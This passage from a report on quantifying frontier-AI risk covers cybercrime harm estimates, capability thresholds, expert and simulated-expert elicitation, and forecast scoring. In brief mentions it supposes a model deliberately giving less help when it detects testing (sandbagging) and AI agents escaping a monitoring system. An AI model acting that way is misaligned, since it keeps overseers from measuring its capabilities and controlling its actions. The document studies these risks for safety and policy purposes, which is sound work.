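| Staff only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

A High rating therefore has no single dollar equivalent. A High model like Mythos Preview could add from almost nothing to $136 billion a year on the middle baseline, according to Anterola and colleagues' figures. A company that wanted to put a number on High would need a separate one for each kind of release.

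The reference point is $1 billion of harm a year. With public access, a model like Mythos Preview would cause an estimated $67.9 billion a year, so a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to stay below the reference point. The figure would be 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest. If harm were proportional to the share of forbidden cyber requests that a model answers, the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse in OpenAI's tests would be nearly six times the 1.5% limit.

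### Which conclusions survive

The added harm from public access stays above $1 billion under every baseline in the range, and would even under a far lower one. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims never report. If that were the whole cost of cybercrime, the added harm would still be about $2.3 billion.

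The result is so robust partly because the limit is so low. On a baseline of $500 billion, a rise of 0.2% is enough to reach $1 billion, and almost any popular tool that saves criminals a little time could have an effect of that size. GovAI originally pointed out that a 20% rise would cross commonly cited damage thresholds, and in March 2026 Lukosiute and colleagues added the rises needed to reach $10 billion (2%) and $1 billion (0.2%).

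A question on the forum LessWrong, *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, raises a problem with a fixed dollar limit on added harm. If cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars a year, a 1% gain in attackers' productivity does more than $10 billion of damage, and by the same logic meaningful improvements to ordinary software might have to be banned. Few people would accept that, since better software does far more good than harm. A fixed limit makes sense only if it is set much higher or if the benefits are also counted.

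The conclusion about vetted access has much weaker support than the one about public access. The total for vetted access stays below $1 billion throughout the table, but it depends on multipliers for which Anterola and colleagues have no source. They assume that vetting leaves the third level of attackers, capable criminal groups, with 0.9% of the exposure they would have under public access. If it left them with 5%, the total on the middle baseline would be about $1.05 billion. Nobody outside a company could determine the right percentage without data on how often criminals pass identity checks, take over other people's accounts or get around the filters, so Anterola and colleagues treat the figure as a target for auditors.

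A bigger problem is that the calculation, like SaferAI's risk models, leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from the two lowest levels of attacker, and Anterola and colleagues judge that AI defences are most mature against the crimes these attackers commit. They therefore recalculate the total on the assumption that defensive AI cancels some of this harm. The total falls to $43.1 billion if half of it is cancelled and to $18.25 billion if all of it is, which is still far above $1 billion.

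However, this test doesn't count any reduction by defensive AI in the crime that would have happened anyway. By these figures, cybercrime costs $500 billion without AI, so defences that cut it by 14% would offset the whole $67.9 billion. It is therefore still unclear whether public access to a strong model raises or lowers the total cost of cybercrime. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that public access would give criminals extra help worth more than $1 billion a year.

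### An annual total and a single disaster

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues' figure is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. They acknowledge this difference and use the legal figure only as an order of magnitude, but the choice of figure matters greatly.

Their inputs also give a rough estimate of how often AI would cause a single disaster of that size. Only two of the ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average. AI adds 1.2 attempts a year at disrupting critical infrastructure, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 attempts a year at a national-scale attack, each with a 0.1% chance. Together they come to one extra success in about 380 years. The true rate would be higher, because some attacks of the other eight types cost far more than their average.

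So the same model is 68 times over the limit by one measure and looks fairly harmless by the other. Neither result is very reliable. Without any AI, the same inputs imply about seven attacks a year that cost $3 billion or more each, which seems far too many. Anterola and colleagues also deliberately set the AI figures for the top two levels low, because they did not assume that Mythos Preview would help states much. Still, company tiers are mostly meant to prevent severe harm, so the probability of a disaster suits them better than a total dominated by phishing.

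### Why the trigger is still a capability test

After these calculations, Anterola and colleagues propose thresholds based on what a model can do rather than a limit in dollars. The lowest applies when a model can complete the whole simulated network attack at least some of the time. They want this to be a minimum for every company, with stricter thresholds above it for finding flaws unaided and for breaking into well-defended targets unaided.

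They give practical reasons for the choice. A threshold of "more than zero" marks a clear change in what models can do, and it is easier to defend than 5%, which somebody would have to justify over 4% or 10%. Outsiders can also run the test themselves, whereas they can't observe how many attacks a model will add. But the test conditions, including how much computing the model may use, have to be fixed in advance. Models get further on this exercise when they can process more text, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest amount tested, so a model that fails within the limit might succeed beyond it.

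The dollar estimate serves only to explain why the change matters and which kinds of release need attention. The trigger doesn't use it, which means that errors in the estimate don't affect the threshold, but also that nobody has derived the threshold from a level of harm.

A $1 billion limit on expected harm and the capability threshold would apply to different models. Even if a model never completes the network test, the estimate of added harm under public access is $49.9 billion, because phishing and the other common crimes don't depend on that test. Completing it in six of ten attempts raises the estimate by only 36%. The $1 billion limit would therefore have applied long before any model reached the capability threshold. The $49.9 billion estimate assumes that a weaker model helps fraudsters as much as Mythos Preview would, which is unlikely. But the total would fall below $1 billion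 only if the model gave them less than about 2% as much help, for instance by raising phishing attempts by less than 0.4% instead of 20%.

A narrower capability may be easier to express in numbers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concerns programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. It concludes that the main obstacle to a destructive worm is the need for a rare kind of exploit, one that takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. It estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly add billions of dollars of harm a year. The figure is rough because it is based on past worms, a risk model and a pilot survey. But it links one ability to one kind of harm, which is closer to what a company would need to put a number on a Critical rating.

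### Too little evidence for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in deaths instead of dollars, but did not reach a figure. In cybersecurity, there is at least some data for each part of the formula, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how many people attempt one each year, how often they succeed or how many would die. Experts can estimate these values, but there are no past attacks to check the estimates against.

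The biological tests are also less useful than the cyber ones. The simulated network attack covers a cyberattack from start to finish, and several models have attempted it. Every biological test has at least one of three flaws: it covers only part of the process, leaves no room for better models to score higher, or hasn't been validated outside the company that runs it. Most of them measure knowledge, but an attacker would also need practical skill and physical resources, where AI's effect is harder to measure.

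Anthropic's trials comparing people's work with and without its models come closest to a complete test. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so all of these results could be due to chance. A model might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

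The practical obstacles are less reassuring than they sound, though Anterola and colleagues take some comfort from them because an attacker has to get past every one. Suppose an attacker has a 25% chance of getting the knowledge right and a 0.1% chance of managing everything else, or 1 in 4,000 overall. If AI raises the first figure to 100%, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. That is still small, but the chance of success and the expected number of deaths have both quadrupled. Better knowledge makes little difference only when the attacker would probably have had it anyway. Anterola and colleagues also point out that an obstacle protects less when there are several ways around it, and that automated laboratories may weaken some of the obstacles.

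They therefore describe their preferred threshold but do not put it into force. It would apply if, by experts' combined estimates, an attacker's chance of success rose by more than a preset factor, such as 2, and most of the increase came at the practical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that several companies accept. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling, is working on this for the European Union.

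### Automated AI research and the rate of progress

AI that speeds up AI research could harm people only indirectly, by making other dangers arrive sooner and leaving less time to prepare for them. There are too many routes from faster research to harm, and no history to estimate them from, so Anterola and colleagues measured the speed of research instead of expected harm.

The companies' own definitions made this fairly easy. OpenAI's threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Anthropic's requires twice the normal rate, and Anthropic measures that over a year. If "several months" means three, the two come to the same amount of extra progress:

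(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

Google DeepMind's threshold refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which could mean either. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of progress at five times the trend for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks.

They tried it on Mythos Preview. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of 2.7, well short of five. In those 134 days, Anthropic gained about seven months of progress beyond the earlier trend, short of the twelve needed to cross the threshold.

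This calculation is easy to check, but the trend is based on two models, and the authors read the scores off a chart. A faster rate might come from more computing power rather than automated research. Anterola and colleagues reply that fast progress is worrying whatever causes it. The measure also lags, because the researchers who built Mythos Preview did not have it to help them. If the model does speed up research, the evidence will appear only in its successors' scores.

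A threshold of five times the trend is numerical, but it isn't a risk threshold, because it is neither a probability nor an amount of harm. A company could adopt it without estimating how likely faster research is to end in disaster.

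## How should experts be asked for these numbers?

All estimates of harm from AI depend heavily on judgement. Police and insurers can estimate how many small businesses paid a ransom last year, but nobody has a record of how many more would have paid if the gangs had used an AI model that solves hard hacking puzzles. Trials that compare people with and without AI could supply some of the missing data, but as Murray and colleagues point out, nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking espionage targets.

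Nuclear regulators also had to get estimates from experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of five American plants, published in 1990, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise against simply asking the most eminent specialist available. Age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well, and a group almost always does at least as well as its best-regarded member. Five to twelve people are usually enough, according to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*. One odd answer can change a smaller group's result a lot, while each person added beyond twelve contributes very little.

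### The IDEA protocol

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known procedure, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everybody's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate).

Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The organisers show everyone the estimates under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what could make the true value higher or lower. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to share evidence and reveal whether they understood the question differently. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these.

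Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef in Australia. In the first round, one expert's answer was so high that the average came to 10.16, although everyone else answered 0.5 or less. Three experts changed their answers after a discussion, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Much of the improvement came from correcting the average's sensitivity to one extreme answer, since the median of the first answers was already 0.5 or less.

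For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first so that people don't settle on a best guess and then add a little on either side. Suppose an expert thinks that a gang will make 200 attempts a year, gives 100 and 500 as the extremes, and is 60% confident in that range. To compare this expert with the others, the analyst stretches everybody's range to the same level of confidence, here 90%:

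lowest = 200 − (200 − 100) × 90/60 = 50

highest = 200 + (500 − 200) × 90/60 = 650

It would be simpler to ask for a 90% range, but people are less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence.

For the probability of a single event, such as a cyber disaster in 2027, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question because few people can explain what it means to be 70% confident that a probability is between 1% and 3%. SaferAI asks all four questions about probabilities too. This is reasonable for ransomware, where the probability can mean the share of many similar attacks that succeed, but would be harder to defend for a unique catastrophe. For a unique catastrophe, Hanea and colleagues would still ask for the extremes, to make people think, but would use only the best guess in the calculation.

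SaferAI also uses the answers in a way that IDEA wasn't designed for. The standard protocol doesn't specify whether a best guess is an average, a median or the most likely value. SaferAI treats it as the most likely value. That is why, in the earlier example, a best guess of $0.3 million for the damage from an attack became a mean of $0.5 million. If the expert had meant $0.3 million as the average, SaferAI's estimate would be two thirds too high.

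Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background figures until the discussion, because people tend to anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one. SaferAI gives its experts the baseline at the start. This is hard to avoid when asking how much AI would change the baseline, but it may well make the estimates of uplift too small.

### Weighting experts by their answers

SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method known as the classical model that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts answer calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each one, an expert typically gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The analyst then computes:

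weight = calibration score × information score

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated percentages. It is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentages were accurate would get a fit at least this poor by chance. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off can get zero weight.

Here are two invented experts who have each answered 20 questions:

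| | Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Ben is overconfident, since eight of the 20 answers fell outside Ben's ranges when only two should have. Even if Ben's information score were twice Ana's, Ana would get about 99% of the weight. So one or two experts on a panel of nine can largely determine the result, which depends heavily on whether the calibration questions were a good test.

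The evidence for weighting experts by their performance is fairly good. Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies, and report that performance weighting usually gives better-calibrated and more informative results than equal weighting. But researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions that matter, so they mostly test the method on calibration questions they held back. Equal weighting also does well in many studies. Lorenz and Fritz report that in a 2019 study of sea-level rise that used Cooke's method, the performance-weighted and equally weighted estimates for 2050 were close.

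Calibration questions take time to write and answer, and nobody has established what makes a good one. Experts on AI and cybercrime could estimate how many victims ransomware gangs will name next quarter, or how a new AI model will score on an unpublished test. Someone who is good at either may still be bad at judging how much AI helps a gang. Murray and colleagues suggest recording experts' predictions about trials of AI assistance before the trials take place, which is a closer match to that judgment. Hanea and colleagues warn against the easier alternative of weighting experts by seniority, citations or their peers' opinions.

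Cooke's method also leaves out the discussion, so that experts don't influence one another. In a third procedure, SHELF, the group talks until it agrees on a single answer. Hanea and colleagues know of no study large enough to show which of the three works best, even though two of these researchers helped write the guide to IDEA and so had some reason to favor it.

### Averaging small probabilities

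When experts disagree about a rare disaster, the choice of average can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose three people estimate the probability of a $10 billion cyberattack next year:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second panel | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 30 | 1 in 21,500 |

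The arithmetic mean adds the three probabilities and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which amounts to averaging the number of zeros. For the first panel, the expected harm is $337 million by the arithmetic mean and $10 million by the geometric mean, so a company with a $100 million limit could pass or fail depending on the formula.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. Expert 3 can go from one in 100,000 to one in a billion without any visible effect. The geometric mean gives low estimates much more influence, and a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. (Many forecasters average the odds instead of the probabilities, which makes almost no difference when the probabilities are this small.)

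Whether to combine experts' estimates with the arithmetic or the geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold different theories of how attackers behave, and each theory is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the probability of the attack. If they share a theory and are making noisy guesses at the same number, too high by a factor of ten as often as too low, the geometric mean is closer to the truth. For decisions about catastrophes, the arithmetic mean is usually safer because one very low estimate can't cancel out a high one, though one very high estimate can largely determine the result.

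Averaging ranges raises a similar problem. Analysts who use IDEA usually average the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. If one expert thinks there are 1 to 3 gangs and another thinks there are 100 to 300, this gives a range of about 50 to 150, which neither of them believes. Hemming and colleagues still recommend the method for its simplicity, but they cite recent analyses of 73 expert panels in which it did worse than averaging the experts' whole distributions. SaferAI averages whole distributions by having its simulation draw one expert at a time. The mean of its result is therefore the arithmetic mean of the experts' means, and one expert with very high figures can dominate it.

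### The 2025 pilot

SaferAI first tried IDEA on a single step of a cyberattack, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In this step, a criminal group develops malware and deploys it against a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts considered five tasks from the Cybench benchmark that the fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

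The team invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but only seven answered every question. The team then excluded two people who had misunderstood the questions. The experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

Much of that last range comes from a split between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy and real malware development is messy, so the same AI model would help only a little. The published answers for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest humans about four hours, show what the discussion did:

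| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

In SaferAI's study, experts moved their estimates towards those of others in their group, and the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Anyone who saw only one group would have thought the experts largely agreed. With five people this could be chance, but it suggests that an expert's answer depended partly on which group they had joined. Organisers could guard against this by running several groups and publishing the results separately, as SaferAI did.

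The discussion also worked as intended. On the easiest task, one person's estimate fell from 75% to 30%. Participants wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. Each group had only 15 minutes per task, and several people evidently answered slightly different questions. Some said seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

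### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI approached 43 specialists for its later study of ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine agreed to take part. They made two rounds of 50 estimates each and met online between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no fixed limit. The disagreement matters for the result because three of the four factors that SaferAI multiplies together are quantities.

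Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they realised the others could be right. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts showed more doubt when they were out of line with the group, and others hardly did. These correlations would be a poor basis for weighting experts, because they measure agreement rather than accuracy, and an expert who was confidently right when everybody else was wrong would score badly.

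Two of the answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, and the expert apparently hadn't looked at the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. Nobody can tell how many of the other answers contain less obvious mistakes.

For an AI model that could solve every benchmark task, the mean of the panel's estimates of total harm was higher than at least three quarters of the estimates, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Those values may reflect a real danger that most experts missed, but a company that reported only the mean would be relying heavily on them.

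### Simulated experts

SaferAI reports that the human panel took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so for the other eight scenarios it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the experts. It also gave the simulated experts the ransomware scenario to see how far it could trust them.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so if the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each half the human figure, the expected harm would be an eighth of the human estimate. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm were much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large.

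The simulated experts also gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. The human experts' estimates had longer tails for more capable imagined AI models, which makes sense because nobody has seen such models in use. The simulated experts' ranges showed no such pattern. Sometimes the simulated experts gave a lower figure for a more capable AI model, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

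Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study). They first used questions with known answers, hiding one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it after seeing the other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other scores.

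The panels did more than remember published results, since their errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without supplying evidence. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlations on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. The panels' ranges were much worse than their best guesses and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a score from a table of similar scores is also far easier than estimating how many gangs will take up ransomware.

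Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's two studies. In the pilot, the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of those from Group A, which expected AI to help a lot, whereas SaferAI had found its own simulated experts agreed with the more conservative humans. When human experts disagree this much, agreement with them is a weak test, because almost any plausible answer will match someone's.

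In the ransomware study, the simulated panels matched the humans well on probabilities but not on the number of attacks. These are the median answers for an AI model that can solve the hardest task:

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attacks per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

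When Opus 4.1 simulates the experts, the estimated number of attacks rises 79-fold, compared with sixfold for the human experts and about fourfold for GPT-5.1. The low figures that SaferAI got from Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be specific to that model rather than typical of simulated experts. Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as police attention and a shortage of victims, so their explanations don't show why one figure is so much higher.

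Giving one AI model several personalities adds little variety to a simulated panel. In the first round, estimates from different personalities on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while estimates from the same personality on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, the gap between personalities had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five invented specialists on one model are closer to one expert than to five, so anyone using simulated panels should include several models and report how far apart their estimates are.

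A question about ransom payments showed the value of written reasoning. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The human experts took the question to be about the $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Either reading could be correct, depending on whether the risk model applies the 30% somewhere else. In the Opus panel, the one member who had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower. Discussion had moved it away from the reading the organisers intended. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

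The researchers could reword their questions and try again because putting all the ransomware questions to GPT-5.1 cost only about $11 and took 11 minutes. They also repeated the sea-level study, which would have required a human panel to meet again, and found that adding observations from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

This makes simulated panels useful for finding badly worded questions and for updating an estimate when a new AI model comes out. They are much less suitable as the only source for the number of attackers, which accounts for most of the uncertainty. None of these tests compares an estimate of AI-enabled harm with harm that later occurred.

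### Narrow steps or total damage

SaferAI asked all of its panels narrow questions and then combined the answers. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had reviewed the pilot paper, questioned this approach in a public exchange with the team in 2026. Roger suspected it would be more accurate to show experts a new AI model, describe everything it can do, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year.

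Roger mainly argued that the important uncertainties are in how the steps interact. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If the damage mounts, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. An expert can take all of this into account when estimating total damage, but not when estimating the chance of a single step. Roger thought that splitting the problem into steps helps more with reactors than with cybercrime.

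SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. It also pointed to a standard textbook on elicitation, *Uncertain Judgments*, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 that favour splitting questions up. SaferAI admitted that the studies are old and may not apply to its kind of risk model. It also wasn't sure that getting better answers to narrow questions makes up for the errors introduced by combining those answers.

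Roger found the textbook evidence interesting but thought that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step and disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have settled that disagreement for them by choosing a formula. Suppose two experts both expect AI to bring 120 gangs, 25 attempts each, an 8% success rate and $0.55 million in damage per success. SaferAI's formula gives $132 million for both, which hides any disagreement about the total. If asked for the total directly, one would say $264 million, because he expects the higher success rate to soon attract twice as many gangs. The other would say $82.5 million, because he expects businesses to improve their defences until the success rate is back at 5%.

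SaferAI's best reply was that people who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks. With narrow questions, the organisers can make sure everybody has the same attack in mind, so any remaining disagreement is about the facts. The pilot and the ransom question weaken this reply, because experts read even those narrow questions in different ways. These differences also count against Roger's proposal, because a question about total damage leaves much more room for misreading.

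A company can't tell from a single total which safeguard to strengthen, though the total may be enough to compare expected harm with a limit. Roger was happy for experts to explain their totals, with rough calculations if they liked, and thought more data on narrow questions would be useful. But Roger wanted the final figure to come from someone who had considered everything important, even if outsiders would find it harder to check.

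Nobody has yet compared the methods on AI risk. SaferAI said it would like to use both and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones, but that it lacked the time and the money to pay more experts. A fair test would randomly assign specialists to two panels and give both the same description of an AI model. Both panels would forecast something that somebody will later count, such as ransom payments by small businesses in the following year, with one panel estimating the steps and the other the total. The organisers would need several such questions, because either panel could get one right by luck.

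## Can estimates of rare catastrophes be checked?

Small businesses pay ransoms every week, so a panel that forecasts those payments soon learns how accurate it is. But if a panel estimates a 1% chance of an AI-enabled epidemic next year, it will learn almost nothing about its accuracy from what happens. The panel already expected a year without an epidemic, and an epidemic wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

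### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make them useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules reward forecasters both for calibration and for telling wet days from dry ones.

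The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and closer to zero is better. Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the average Brier score is:

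p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't do anything about p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p.

This formula also barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads loses 0.01 on average. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance to an event with a true probability of 1% loses only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, although the mistake would make a company's estimate of expected harm ten times too low. The logarithmic score penalizes this error more, but only if the event happens, in which case the 0.1% forecast scores −6.9 and a correct one scores −4.6.

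Forecasts of the amount of harm have the same weakness. Suppose two analysts agree about ordinary cybercrime, but one also allows a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster. That adds $1 billion to this analyst's expected annual harm, but lowers the analyst's logarithmic score by only 0.0001 in a year without the disaster. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that forecasts with similar average scores can have different tails. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) found that no scoring rule can elicit certain tail properties under the conditions they studied.

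### How much a quiet record proves

If a disaster has the same probability p every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly probability of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without one. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and four years without a disaster only show that the yearly probability is below about 53%. The first figure uses the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of years. That approximation is too rough for four years, so the 53% is calculated exactly.

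Nuclear regulators can pool the records of hundreds of reactors. Pooling works less well for AI models because they share attackers and defences. Companies also replace models within months, and a year without incidents from a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one.

Comparing two forecasters takes fewer observations, but still a lot. Suppose one says 1% and the other 0.1% on every question, and 1% is right. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are under one forecast than under the other. On average, each question adds this much to its logarithm:

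0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3, so it takes roughly 210 independent questions to expect that much evidence. Even then, the result depends on a handful of events:

| Events in 210 questions | Chance of this result | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1%, by 6.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 26% | 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1%, by 15 to 1 |
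| 3 or more | 35% | 1%, by at least 150 to 1 |

About one time in eight, a record of 210 questions would point to the wrong forecaster. If 0.1% were right instead, expecting equally strong evidence would take about 445 questions, and telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 would take more than 2,000. Nobody has even 210 independent questions about AI catastrophes. Questions about 210 countries in the same year wouldn't be independent, since one epidemic or computer worm could hit them all.

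### Common harms and near misses

Since catastrophes can't supply enough data, forecasters test their methods on something that happens more often. A company could run its risk model on past years and compare the results with known losses from fraud or ransomware. It could also forecast next year's losses. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, did this in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published in 2026. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects the following:

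| AI progress to 2030 | Reported losses in 2026 | In 2028 | In 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts will soon be tested. If they prove accurate, the panel will deserve more trust about fraud, which makes up much of the total in estimates like those of Anterola and colleagues, but only slightly more about attacks on power grids.

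Suppose the data show that one attack in 100 costs more than $10 million. If every tenfold increase in damage makes attacks ten times rarer, one in 100,000 will cost more than $10 billion. If it makes them a hundred times rarer, one in 100 million will. An analyst with enough data on moderate attacks can tell which pattern holds among them, but not whether it continues up to $10 billion.

Astronomers use thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. This extrapolation works because physics connects an asteroid's size to its energy, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

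Near misses provide data closer to the disaster itself. Suppose companies catch 50 AI agents a year getting past a monitoring system, and experts think one such escape in 10,000 would end in catastrophe. The estimated risk of catastrophe is then 0.5% a year. After a few years the figure of 50 is well established, but the 1 in 10,000 is still a guess, so the estimate is no more reliable than that guess. The count can also rise just because companies start looking harder.

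### Two early tests in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk shows that a forecast can fail one test while its main claim remains untested. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

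The experts also estimated the risk at 1.25% if an AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies protected their AI models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A regulator would want this kind of comparison because it estimates how much safeguards reduce the risk.

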